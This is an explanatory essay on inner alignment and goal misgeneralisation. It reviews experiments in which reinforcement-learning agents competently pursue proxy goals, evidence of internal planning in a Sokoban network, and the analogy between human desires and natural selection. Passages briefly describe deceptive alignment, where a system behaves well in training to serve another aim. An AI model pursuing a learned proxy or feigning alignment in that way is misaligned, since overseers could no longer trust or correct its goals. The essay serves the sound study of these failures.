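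Nothing in the training required the agents to choose consistently between two unfamiliar objects, but on the whole they did. Brown and Young gave every object a score s for each agent and modelled the choices as

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

so that an object with a lead of 1 wins about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in nearly 90% of the remaining pairs. This is good evidence that the agents had stable preferences, though a system of fixed rules could also produce choices that fit such scores.

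The agents' preferences reflected their whole training history. After the second stage, agents still favoured the features of their first goal, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, agents came to favour it more strongly and learned much less about whatever was new. For instance, an agent trained on red crosses and then on black crosses would mostly learn to like crosses more. Brown and Young predicted much of this with a simple model that had 57 adjustable numbers for 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order mattered less than having had another goal at all. The agents all had the same kind of network, and the researchers trained each one only once, so language models may well behave differently.

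Even in simple mazes, it is hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. Shape usually influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. This agent followed colour instead, going to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

### Choosing the training levels

If a proxy survives because training rarely separates it from the reward, designers could deliberately look for situations that separate the two. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse this with a mouse that should find cheese. Suppose the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of training mazes, and finding it earns a reward of 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages 0.99, only 0.01 below the best possible result. Ordinary training maximises the average reward but never reaches the maximum exactly, so if it stops within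 0.01 of the maximum, it may produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a policy that pursues the proxy can count as nearly optimal whenever the share of levels that separate the proxy from the reward is no larger than the error that training tolerates. The theorem shows only that this failure is possible, not how likely it is.

Their alternative relies on regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent actually gets:

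regret = (best possible return on the level) − (the agent's return on it)

An adversary selects the levels where the agent's regret is largest, and the agent trains on those. The mouse that runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a regret of 1 when it is elsewhere, so the adversary will keep selecting levels where the cheese is elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best return on any mixture of the available levels, including mixtures that never occurred in training.

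Real adversaries are less thorough. In the corner maze, ordinary training succeeded only when at least about 10% of the levels had the cheese outside the corner, whereas all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. In a maze where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, ordinary training also succeeded at about 1%. The strongest method edited levels to create new ones and used a separate program to calculate the best possible return. It worked in all three games whenever the researchers included any levels where the proxy and the goal differed, down to one in 100,000. But designers seldom have such a program. When the same editing method instead estimated the best return from the highest score so far, it did worse than ordinary training on Keys and Chests. Agents rarely get a high score by chance in a maze with few chests, so the method underestimated how much reward they were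 missing.

The approach also assumes that designers can generate the revealing levels and that the reward is still correct in them. The agent in *CoinRun* (2023) instead kept learning without reward information in levels where the coin was in new places, and the paper reports that it generalised correctly.

### Planning inside a network

All these results concern what agents do. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate learned optimisation, since an agent might keep to the right without comparing any plans. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of planning inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The programmers gave the network neither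 a model of the game nor a search procedure.

Bush and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called probes, to read the network's internal activity. For each square of the board, the probes predicted from which side the player would next step onto it and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. They did far better than similar probes given only the board, which suggests that the network had computed these future moves itself. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to extend these routes from both ends at once, and it changed some that were blocked or too long. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five moves, the routes improved during that time.

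Bush and colleagues tested whether the routes guided behaviour by altering them. They used 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long path. They added the pattern that meant "never step here" to the network's activity along the short path, together with a pattern that pointed to the long one. The player then took the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer altered, compared with about 30% when they added random patterns. Similar changes to the planned route of a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases.

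A network that forms plans, evaluates them and acts on the result comes close to what Hubinger and colleagues mean by a learned optimiser. However, the probes found routes, but not a separate objective that the network used to rank them. The network also had the right goal, since it solved the puzzles. So there is good evidence that training can produce internal planning and that it can produce competent pursuit of the wrong goal, but neither experiment shows both in the same network. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in another type of network, but they say it remains an open question whether agents in general learn to plan.

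### Search and fixed rules

Rafael Harth's *Inner Alignment* guide describes an image classifier that learned to recognise cats from photographs in which every cat was white, and that now labels anything white with four legs as a cat. Harth calls this a problem of distributional robustness, meaning that the training examples did not represent what came later. He reserves the term "inner alignment" for cases like the red-door maze, where the system is searching. Some readers asked what the difference was. Both systems learned something that matched the right answer only in training, and one could equally say that the classifier has an inner goal of finding white four-legged shapes.

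Harth answered that the maze-solver runs a search, while the classifier only applies rules. He thinks most of the danger comes from search, because a system without it probably cannot do large-scale harm, and because only a system that searches can behave well in training as a means to some other end. A reader objected that one could describe the steps of any rule-based system as a search, and the maze-solver as applying the rule "return the shortest path to the next red door". Harth admitted that he knew no simple way to distinguish the two. He could say only that a dangerous system must have a very large set of possible outputs, some of them harmful. He added that there might be no sharp boundary, only increasing competence, with deception becoming possible at some point.

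Part of the dispute is over how to define goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving search out of their definition. They are willing to count a classifier that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies but learned to detect snow because all the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow.

Another reader gave a better reason to care about search. Rules learned in training depend on regularities in the training situations, so they are less likely to work the more a new situation differs from those. A system that searches can detect that its usual method fails and find another, so it will be harder to stop if its goal is wrong. The Sokoban results give this some support, because the network kept forming plans in levels with extra boxes and in levels where walls appeared or disappeared.

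But an agent can also pursue the wrong goal competently by following fixed rules, without any search. This is true of a CoinRun agent if all it learned is "keep right and avoid monsters", which works on any level. Other rules are more fragile. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents an agent whose policy is a readable decision tree, trained on a grid where the goal and a patch of lava never move. Its rules are enough for that exact grid, but reading them shows that the agent has not learned the general task. How well an agent can pursue a wrong goal outside training thus depends on how much the route to that goal changes, and search matters most when the old route no longer works.

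The type of network also doesn't show whether a system searches. One reader compared a network that processes each input in a single pass to a giant look-up table, and suspected that search might require recurrence, in which a network feeds its results back into itself. Bush and colleagues' main network is recurrent, but they also report evidence of planning in a non-recurrent network.

### What an inner objective adds

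"Generalised wrongly" can describe any system from a confused robot to the agent that followed its partner. "Goal misgeneralisation" applies only when a system competently pursues the wrong thing. "Inner misalignment", in the strict sense, also means that the cause is a search inside the system guided by the wrong objective.

That claim has practical consequences, as a toy example from Shah and colleagues shows. An assistant books flights for Alice by scoring each one on its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. It learns the three weights from her past choices. Alice dislikes stops most of all, and on both earlier occasions the only non-stop flight was at night and was not the cheapest. The assistant might conclude that she likes expensive night flights, and then pick the worst flight on a new list. Its search for the highest-scoring flight works perfectly, so correcting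 the three weights would fix its behaviour on every future list. If its behaviour came from a large set of separate habits instead, there would be no single place to correct it.

If a system has the wrong objective, improving another part of it can also do harm. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), an agent that plans with a biased estimate of reward may do worse if it predicts the results of its actions better, because it then pursues the wrong goal more competently. Training that usually makes an agent less clumsy could therefore make this one more dangerous. Deceptive alignment also requires an objective and the ability to plan, and a classifier that detects snow has neither.

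The idea of an inner objective explains much less about how the wrong goal arises. In CoinRun, it arose because the training levels fitted more than one goal and something about the network or the learning algorithm favoured "move right". This explanation holds whether or not the agent searches. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the reward or that turn up more often, but this is not enough to predict whether an agent will follow colour or shape. Varying the training levels also works as a remedy without anyone knowing what is inside the network.

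People clearly do search for ways to get what they want. Someone who buys condoms before a weekend away is planning to have sex without reproducing. This can fairly be called "inner misalignment", but the term doesn't explain why natural selection produced people who want sex so much more reliably than they want to reproduce.

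## The human case: what natural selection favoured and what people want

Natural selection changed which genes were common. Those genes built brains that find some things pleasant, such as an orgasm, and others painful, such as a burn. These innate rewards influence what each person learns to want over a lifetime. The learned desires might be for a particular partner, a second child or no children at all. Comparing people with trained AI systems therefore involves three levels: fitness, innate reward and learned desire.

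| Term | Trained AI system | Human case |
|---|---|---|
| Search process | Gradient descent or another learning algorithm | Natural selection |
| What the process changes | A network's parameters | The genes in a population |
| Training reward | The designers' score, such as 10 for the coin in CoinRun | Inclusive genetic fitness |
| Innate reward | No counterpart in the red-door maze or CoinRun | Pleasure in sex, the taste of sugar, pain |
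| Learned optimiser | A network that searches among plans | A person's brain |
| Learned objective | Whatever the network's search ranks plans by, such as reaching something red | Learned desire: wanting a partner, wanting or not wanting children |
| Training situations | Levels with the coin at the far right | The environments in which human ancestors lived |
| New situations | Levels with the coin somewhere else | Societies with contraceptives, sperm banks and cheap sugar |

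Innate reward is the hardest row to fill in for a machine. In CoinRun the reward came from outside the network and ended with training, whereas a person's brain produces its own rewards and goes on learning from them for life. (Byrnes's brain-like AI would have a counterpart.)

Writers who use the comparison disagree about what in humans corresponds to the learned objective. In *Inner Alignment*, Harth describes it as avoiding pain and seeking pleasure, which is innate reward, though he allows that some people have other aims, such as the well-being of all possible minds. Hubinger and colleagues mention the decision not to have children, which expresses a learned desire.

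The choice matters because a gap can open between fitness and innate reward, or between innate reward and learned desire. Sex with a condom shows the first gap. It can be about as pleasant as sex that might lead to a child, so this gap would exist even if everybody pursued only pleasure. A monk who keeps a vow of celibacy shows the second, since he would enjoy sex but has come to want something else more. Learned desires can also bring people back towards fitness. A couple in fertility treatment may put up with months of injections for the sake of a child who has not yet given them any pleasure. The common statement that people want sex but not reproduction therefore mixes two levels, since pleasure in sex is innate, while the wish to have children, or not to have them, may be largely learned.

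### Yudkowsky's two essays

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, set out the human half of the comparison in two short essays in 2007, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* and *Thou Art Godshatter*. Neither essay is about training neural networks. The first takes its title and main idea from a 1992 chapter by John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology. In a passage quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, Tooby and Cosmides base the idea on the fact that natural selection cannot fit an individual's behaviour to a particular situation. Selection can only spread mechanisms that worked in the past, and individuals then run those mechanisms whatever their circumstances.

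Yudkowsky uses taste as an example. A liking for sugar and fat once led people to scarce foods, but now it leads them to ice cream. He says that nobody deliberately pursuing reproductive fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving.

His account of the taste bud already contains the three levels. At the level of fitness, ancestors who liked sugar left more descendants. They passed on a sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry, which makes sweet food rewarding. The taste bud makes a person want more food like what they just ate, and the person then plans how to get it. In a rich country, that plan may lead to chocolate, weight gain, fewer dates and fewer children, even though the taste bud evolved because liking sugar led to more descendants.

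People do not ask themselves what would have maximised their ancestors' fitness, and many of the things they do, such as eating chocolate, have no ancestral equivalent. Yudkowsky therefore thinks it is not quite right to say that people today do whatever would have spread their genes in a hunter-gatherer society.

*Thou Art Godshatter* points out that people have no instinctive revulsion at condoms, and that the brain does not check whether sex could lead to conception before it produces pleasure. Yudkowsky asks why evolution did not instead produce creatures that care only about fitness. Such creatures would have sex only to reproduce. Grandmothers would look after their grandchildren until they became a net drain on the family's resources, and would then kill themselves. He believes such a creature is possible in principle. He argues that it would not starve without hunger, because it would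 eat if it wanted descendants and knew that starvation would prevent them.

He explains this partly by the order of events. Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could plan far ahead. An animal that eats sugary food in autumn can store fat, survive the winter, mate in spring and have offspring in summer. It cannot foresee any of this, but it can learn to return to a tree whose apples taste good. The useful rewards were therefore closely connected to what the animal did and only distantly to reproduction. When animals capable of general planning appeared, they planned how to get the rewards already in place. This took a much smaller change than rebuilding the brain around fitness, and natural selection works through small changes. People also lacked the concept of fitness. Nobody understood natural selection until the nineteenth century, and inclusive fitness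 is a more recent and subtler idea.

The essay gives a plausible history but little direct evidence for it. It concludes that a single criterion, fitness, produced "a thousand shards of desire". Yudkowsky's examples include sex, sugar, status, music and the love of sons and daughters. So in this early version of the argument, people care about their children but have no general concern for fitness.

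### The comparison applied to AI

Hubinger and colleagues describe the human case in terms of learned optimisers. They write that plants carry out heuristics that evolution has already selected, whereas people also search for ways to reach goals. People can therefore do things that are entirely new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers. People tend not to care how common their gene variants are in the population, so new behaviour that serves their goals can be very bad for their fitness. Hubinger and colleagues give the decision not to have children only as "a possible example" of this.

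Scott Alexander made sex the central example in Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), a popular explanation of their paper. He writes that a drive towards sex reliably led to reproduction in an environment without contraceptives or pornography. Alexander knows that this is why he has the drive, but knowing it does not make him want reproduction instead of sex.

He then admits that he wants children, but considers this only mildly awkward for the argument, because he has no wish to donate to hundreds of sperm banks to make his genes as common as possible. He likes children and feels some vague moral obligations concerning them. He suggests that this liking is another proxy, perhaps a little more robust than the sex drive but not fundamentally different. If Alexander is typical, it is too strong to say that people want sex and not reproduction.

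### How often people want a baby

Psychologists have tried to measure the wish for a child separately from the wish for sex. Brase and Brase (2012), in *Emotional Regulation of Fertility Decision Making*, studied what popular culture calls baby fever, a visceral physical and emotional desire to have a baby. They asked 337 students and 853 people from a general internet sample to rate how often they felt this desire. Women and men differed in how often they wanted a baby, and differences in how often they wanted sex did not fully explain this.

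Kansas State University's *Ga ga for goo goo* (2011) reports that women wanted a child more often than they wanted sex, while men wanted sex more often than a child. For the women in these studies, the slogan was the wrong way round, at least as a claim about how often a desire comes up. Gary Brase told Live Science that women feel the desire for a child less often as they get older and as they have children, while for men it tends to become more frequent. The ratings do not show how strong a desire was or what anyone would give up for it, and the samples did not represent any country's population.

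In these studies, three factors predicted how much people wanted a baby. Pleasant experiences, such as cuddling babies or looking at baby clothes, increased the desire, while crying, tantrums and dirty nappies reduced it. The third factor was what people would have to give up in education, career, money and social life to have a child. Some people scored high on both the pleasant and the unpleasant factors and felt torn.

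Brase and Brase considered three explanations for the desire for a baby: it might be learned with gender roles, a by-product of the urge to look after any cute baby, or an evolved signal that now would be a good time to have a child. Gary Brase said the first two received little support as the main causes. If the third is right, natural selection did produce a feeling that concerns children more directly than pleasure in sex does. But other people's babies trigger the desire, which would fit the by-product explanation about as well, so its origin remains uncertain. In either case, the desire is a response to babies and the things around them, and it can fade after two children even if a third would raise a person's fitness.

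### How many children people want

On a much larger scale, the United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA) and the polling company YouGov surveyed about 14,000 people in 14 countries. UNFPA (2025) reported that one in five people expect not to have the number of children they desire. UNFPA's *The fertility fallacy* (2025) explains that this figure includes people who expect to have more children than they want, as well as those who expect to have fewer.

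Nater (2025), in *The “real fertility crisis”?*, gives the breakdown. Among adults of reproductive age, 11% expected fewer children than their ideal, 7% expected more, and 37% expected to reach it. The other 45% did not know or would not say. People over 50, who had presumably finished having children, could report what had actually happened. Of these, 31% had had fewer children than they wanted, 12% had had more, and 38% had had their ideal number. (Nater writes for Population Connection, a group that wants to see population growth stop, but her figures come from UNFPA's own survey.)

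Many people therefore would like more children than they have, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they want only sex. Only 7% of men and 8% of women in the survey wanted no children. The most common ideal was two, chosen by 38% of women and 35% of men. About 15% of each sex wanted three, and around a tenth wanted four or more. If "four or more" is counted as four, the average among those who named a number is about 2.1. People who wanted as many descendants as possible would have named much higher numbers.

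UNFPA's *Young adults want relationships, children and hopeful futures* (2026), a newer and larger survey, found a similar pattern among 108,926 internet users aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries and territories. Most wanted children, and a small minority wanted none. The highest-rated reason for having children was the joy and happiness they bring, which 80% rated as important. The respondents do not represent the world's population, and UNFPA warns against treating the results as estimates for any country. Still, the highest-rated reason is close to innate reward, because respondents expected to enjoy their children, as Alexander does.

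In the same survey, 72% said money and housing were important barriers to having children. UNFPA's *Findings Overview* (2026) reports that two children was the most common ideal in five of seven groups of countries, while larger families were more popular in much of sub-Saharan Africa.

### Contraception, birth rates and sperm banks

Contraception is the first piece of evidence on the other side. People go to some trouble and expense to have sex without having a child, and they still enjoy it. Even without successful contraception, people often have sex when they don't want a child. In UNFPA's 2025 survey, about a third of respondents said that they or a partner had experienced an unintended pregnancy. That figure does not measure only the pull of sexual pleasure. A third of women and a quarter of men in the survey said that they had felt unable to refuse sex, and some of the pregnancies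 may have begun that way.

Birth rates have also fallen, from a world average of about five births per woman in the 1950s and 1960s to just above two in 2024, according to UN figures in allAfrica's *Young People Value Partnership and Parenthood but Barriers Block Their Dreams*. The average is projected to reach 1.8 by 2100. The rate is already below 2.1 in 55% of countries and areas, where two thirds of the world's people live. A population needs a rate of roughly 2.1 to replace itself when few people die young and nobody migrates.

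These rates don't directly measure how many children people want. South Korean women have 0.8 children on average, though two was by far the most popular ideal for both sexes. Many Nigerian women have more children than they want, since the average there is 4.3 and only 21% of Nigerian women in the UNFPA survey wanted four or more. The fall in the worldwide average therefore shows that people tend to stop at a small number of children once they can control how many they have, not that they have stopped wanting children.

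Someone who thinks people do seek fitness could reply that having a small family is a sensible way to pursue it. Fitness depends on descendants who survive and reproduce, and parents who put all their money and attention into two children might have more grandchildren than parents who had six. If so, counting births would underestimate the fitness of people with small families. Concern about housing and secure work would also fit this view, since both help children do well.

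Sperm donation is a better test because somebody else brings up the child and pays for it, so the expense cannot explain a man's lack of interest. A man who wanted fitness should be eager to donate, and even pay to be accepted, because he could have descendants with little effort or expense. *Inner Alignment* uses the fact that sperm banks have to pay donors as its main sign of how far human goals have drifted from fitness. Harth gives no figures, and some men may donate without payment to help people who cannot otherwise have children. But the argument requires only that few men treat donation as an exceptional opportunity.

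The slogan can be corrected. People enjoy sex whether or not it could lead to a child, and they often take steps to prevent pregnancy. Most also want children, usually about two, mainly because they expect to love and enjoy them. Very few want as many descendants as they could have. This version doesn't assume that people are indifferent to children, and it still leaves a wide gap between what selection favoured and what people want.

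### The exchange under Harth's guide

*Inner Alignment* offers an explanation for the gap between what natural selection favoured and what people want, which started a short argument among its readers. Harth observes that inclusive genetic fitness is quite a simple goal that can be stated in a sentence, but he thinks brains do not represent it because the effects of actions on fitness are so hard to work out. If he is right, whether training gives a system a particular goal depends on both how complex the goal is and how hard it is to judge which actions serve it.

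A reader doubted that this was the obstacle in many real cases. Many young men, the reader wrote, feel that they want to have as much sex as possible but not to father as many children as possible. The reader was not sure why, but did not think the concept of having children was too hard for a brain to compute, since people's picture of the world already includes the idea "my kids".

Harth suggested that a desire for children would not work very well because the reward comes too late. A child arrives nine months after sex, and people tend to discount the future. He also asked how genes could build in such a desire at all. A brain has to form the idea "my kids" from experience, and genes would somehow have to connect that idea to reward.

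The reply to Harth accepted that the delay makes it hard to get a brain to want babies, but questioned his original explanation. A brain that understood that its aim was to have many descendants could work out that having a lot of sex would help, so natural selection would not need to add a separate desire for sex. People do seem to have some desire for descendants beyond the desire for sex. On this view, pleasure in sex is a performance optimisation, a shortcut to a solution the brain could have reached anyway. Another comment in the discussion gives a similar example, the fear reflex that snakes set off. Someone who knew about venom could reason that it was best to step back, but the reflex is quicker.

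The shortcut theory plausibly explains how pleasure in sex might have been useful alongside other desires, but not why people stay attached to the shortcut when it no longer leads to children. A driver who wants to get home will ignore a satnav that directs him into a lake, but people who know that contraception prevents children still enjoy and seek out sex, and most of them do not regard this as a malfunction. So people now want pleasure in sex for its own sake, whatever its original function.

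The first reader's example also favours the objection. The contrast between wanting sex and wanting children is probably sharpest among young men, if Brase and Brase's results are a guide, and it would not have fit many of the women in their studies. But it fits a large group, and that is enough to raise the question, because those young men know that sex can produce children.

The objection also changes the subject. Harth was writing about the problem of working out whether an action will raise or lower fitness. The reader replied that people have the idea of their own children, but that is a point about representing a goal, which is a different ability. A beginner at chess can understand checkmate without knowing which move will bring it about. Similarly, a person with the concept "my kids" could want children without knowing which of today's choices will lead to healthy children in ten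 years.

The other change replaces fitness with number of children. Fitness also counts help to other relatives, and almost nobody in history has had a concept of it. But nearly everyone has had the concept of a son or daughter, so natural selection could have made people want large families without giving them a theory of genes. Harth's explanation could therefore be right about fitness and still fail to explain why people do not want as many children as possible. The same limitation applies to Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and to Alexander's that an early hominid could not have understood what an allele is.

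There are several possible reasons why people did not evolve a desire for many children as dependable as the desire for sex. One is that the computation is difficult. Harth's reply gave two more, the delay before a child arrives and the problem of building the desire in. Alexander's remark about an environment without contraceptives suggests a fourth, that if sex led to children often enough, a separate desire for children may have added little.

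## First explanation: the effects of actions on fitness are too hard to work out

Harth's explanation condenses an argument by Hubinger and colleagues that proxies save computation for learned optimisers in general. A creature that cares only about spreading its genes has to work out which actions would help to spread them. A creature that likes food and dislikes injury can skip that step, because natural selection has already favoured the likes and dislikes that helped its ancestors reproduce.

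### Proxies as saved computation

Someone who cared only about their genes would have no direct reason to eat, keep friends or avoid getting hurt. They would have to infer that each of these helps their genes in the long run. The inference takes effort that could have gone into making better plans, and it can go wrong. Hubinger and colleagues think it might have required an unfeasible amount of computation for early humans, because they had so little information. Food, company and mates are much easier to pursue directly, and in the ancestral environment they were correlated with survival and reproduction. Humans who wanted these things for their own sake could therefore put their effort into getting them.

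Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a child who cares only about its genes and has to figure out why it should not stub its toe. A stubbed toe would slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. To see this, the child would need to know something about injuries and about its own adult life, and it would have to finish the reasoning before it stubbed its toe. A real child learns to look where it is going because stubbing a toe hurts.

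The saving depends on a fairly stable connection between the proxy and the training reward. A proxy that sometimes misleads can still be worth having if it frees enough effort to make better plans. Hubinger and colleagues expect more pressure towards proxies in complex environments, where there is more to work out and there are more proxies to choose from.

A penalty on computing time adds to this pressure. Suppose training scores a network on its reward minus 0.5 for each unit of time it takes to decide. A network that reasons from the true objective earns 100 but needs 12 units, so it scores 94. One that pursues a good proxy earns 97 but needs only 2 units, so it scores 96 and training favours it. Designers therefore face a trade-off, because the penalty makes learned optimisers less likely, since ready-made rules are quicker than searching, but makes any that do appear more likely to pursue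 a proxy.

Brains have similar drawbacks. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, mention the energy that human brains use, the danger that babies' large heads pose to mothers, and the length of human childhood.

### Tastes that correct mistaken beliefs

The economists Samuelson and Swinkels ask why people have a taste for anything besides successful descendants. They answer that natural selection can adjust tastes much more easily than it can give people correct beliefs.

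In their model, an agent makes a single choice. It can accept an option, such as a risky opportunity to eat, or reject it. If it accepts, it succeeds with probability p, where success means surviving long enough to reproduce. If it rejects the option, it succeeds with probability q. The agent sees only a signal about each probability, possibly a misleading one, and it uses the same fixed rule to turn both signals into estimates. Success gives the agent a utility of 1, utility being the economists' measure of how much an agent values something. Accepting the option gives it a further utility y, whatever happens next. It therefore accepts if

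y + δ > 0

where δ is its estimate of p − q. Agents with different values of y succeed at different rates, and the value that leads to success most often spreads through the population. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that this value satisfies

E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0

An agent with a taste of y is undecided when δ = −y. According to the equation, at the best y, accepting and rejecting are in fact equally good on average in those cases. If undecided agents would do better by accepting, a slightly larger y would make them accept and raise their success rate. If an agent's beliefs are already right on average in the cases where it thinks the two options are equally good, the best y is zero, so the agent needs to value only success.

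In one example, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent sees it exactly. Rejecting the option always gives a one in three chance of success, but the agent's signal about this is random noise between 0 and 1. The best taste is y = 1/3. With no taste for the option, the agent succeeds 50% of the time, which is no better than always accepting. The taste raises this to about 52.5%, while an agent that knew the true odds would reach 55.6%, so the taste makes up for less than half of what the agent loses through ignorance.

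In this model, an innate reward reflects only the part of an act's value that the agent fails to see. For instance, people who like sex and know that courtship leads to it do not need a separate liking for courtship.

Natural selection can adjust desires more easily than it can improve beliefs about how actions affect fitness. Samuelson and Swinkels use carrots as an example. If some people like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour whichever degree of liking works best, however complicated the effects of vitamin A are. Building knowledge of those effects into a brain would take far more trial and error. Similarly, random mutations can easily make sexual desire stronger or weaker, but they are much less likely to produce a person who knows from birth that a random sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a birth, and that the chance depends on the partner's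 age and health.

People could not easily learn such facts from experience either. Samuelson and Swinkels credit the economist Arthur Robson with the point that someone who valued only descendants would have too small a sample to learn from. A person who tried to judge foods by how many children followed would have only a few births to learn from, while a person with a taste for certain nutrients gets feedback at every meal.

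### The hungry-thirsty experiment

The model covers one decision by an agent whose beliefs follow a fixed rule. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put a similar question about agents that learn throughout their lives. They separated fitness, by which the researchers judge a whole life, from reward, from which the agent learns while it lives. In a follow-up, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, express the problem as

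r* = argmax_r E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one life, F(h) is the fitness achieved in that life, and E is an average over environments and lives. The optimal reward r* is the one that gives agents the highest average fitness when they learn from it. If fitness is the number of children, an obvious candidate is a reward of 1 for each birth and 0 for everything else. The search includes this reward, so r* can't do worse than it. The researchers wanted to know whether another reward would do better, and what it would look like.

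Their hungry-thirsty experiment takes place on a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. One corner has food and another has water, and these locations change from one life to the next but not during a life. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one time step and adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step, so a drink lasts about ten steps on average.

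The agents learned by Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the discounted reward to come from each action in each situation. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst, and measured how much fitness agents accumulated over lives of 75,000 steps. The best reward function was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
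| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A reward that depended only on fitness would have the same number in both columns. The agents were hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, the reward is 0.04 lower at every step when the agent is thirsty. An agent that avoids thirst for ten hungry steps therefore gains about 0.4, which is less than it gets for a single meal.

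Many reward functions outperformed the best one based only on fitness, and all of them penalised thirst. Fitness was highest when the penalty was 0.04. Some rewards made relief from thirst so attractive that agents were thirsty much less often but did not eat often enough.

An agent rewarded only for eating has to learn that it must drink before it can eat. With the best reward function, the agent gets more reward as soon as it drinks, so it has a reason to return to the water before it has learned how water helps. It still has to learn where the food and water are, because their locations change from life to life and a fixed reward function can only capture what is true in every environment.

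A proxy can remain attractive when it is no longer useful. In a grid with water but no food, an agent with this reward would still get more reward by drinking, because its reward would be 0.04 higher on each step when it wasn't thirsty, even though drinking could never lead to a meal. Singh and colleagues did not run this variation, but this result follows from the reward they found.

Another of their experiments resembles childhood. The agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the prey inside escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. Of 54,000 reward functions, the best gave a hungry agent −0.01 when it had just opened a box and −0.05 at other times. Agents with this reward kept opening boxes even when this didn't increase their fitness, and they were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best reward based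 only on fitness had to start learning then that opening boxes led to food.

### Limits of the learner

Singh and colleagues say in the follow-up that a reward based on fitness would be enough for agents with a suitable learning method, an unchanging environment and enough time to learn. Other rewards help because real agents have limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis tested this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010) by varying how many steps ahead an agent could plan.

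The agent is a bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of another. The bird can see the worm, but from some places it has to plan eight steps ahead to foresee eating it. The researchers compared a reward for eating worms with the best combination of two rewards, one for eating worms and one for taking actions the bird had not taken recently in its current position.

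Without planning, the bird moved at random whatever its reward. When it could plan eight or more steps ahead, the reward for worms alone was already optimal. The extra reward for untried actions helped most between these extremes, in some cases at least as much as planning two more steps ahead. Without it, a bird too far from the worm to foresee eating it has no reason to prefer one move to another. The extra reward makes the bird explore systematically instead of wandering.

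In a second version, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but could not see the worm until it reached it, and it did not keep track of which corridors it had already searched. The results, converted to worms per 10,000 steps, were:

| Agent | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Reward for worms only | fewer than 1 |
| Random movement | 60 |
| Best combination of rewards | 745 |
| Agent that keeps track of its search | 1,153 |

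The agent rewarded only for worms did worse than random movement because it expected food where it had found some before and got stuck. Its goal was exactly the researchers' goal, but its model of the world was bad.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without such limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from its designers' goal. Samuelson and Swinkels reach a similar conclusion. In their model, an agent that fully understands how the world works does strictly better if it values only descendants than if it also values eating and sex.

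These results make it credible that limited learners benefit from proxies, but they are weaker evidence about where human desires came from. The researchers built small worlds where they could find the best reward, and Sorg and colleagues chose the reward for untried actions because they expected it to help. Nobody has measured how much worse a human would do with a reward based on fitness alone.

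### Rewards that evolve

In these experiments, the researchers searched for good rewards themselves. Ackley and Littman had already let an evolving population do the searching. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether simulated organisms could learn when natural selection was the only feedback. They found that learning and evolution together were more successful than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. As nobody supplied a reward, the organisms' standard for judging what was good had to evolve as well. (According to Singh and colleagues, what evolved there was closer to a learned estimate of value than to a basic reward such as relief from hunger.)

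An animal does not live to see its final number of descendants, so it cannot learn from that number which actions helped its fitness. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that learning can therefore improve an animal's behaviour only if the animal has an innate way of evaluating how its actions affect fitness. Their example is pain, which usually accompanies damage to the body. They simulated populations in which such evaluations evolved along with the behaviour they guided.

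A more recent simulation, *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024), suggests that selection adjusts a reward only when the reward makes enough difference to survival. When food was too plentiful, evolution stopped. Rewards for less important foods were also less stable than rewards for normal food.

### Pain and hunger

This explanation is strongest for pain, which saves a person from having to work out how each injury would affect fitness. People could get hurt many times a day, often with no time to think, and babies cannot reason about the future at all. Even an adult who understood exactly how injuries affect fitness would react too slowly without pain.

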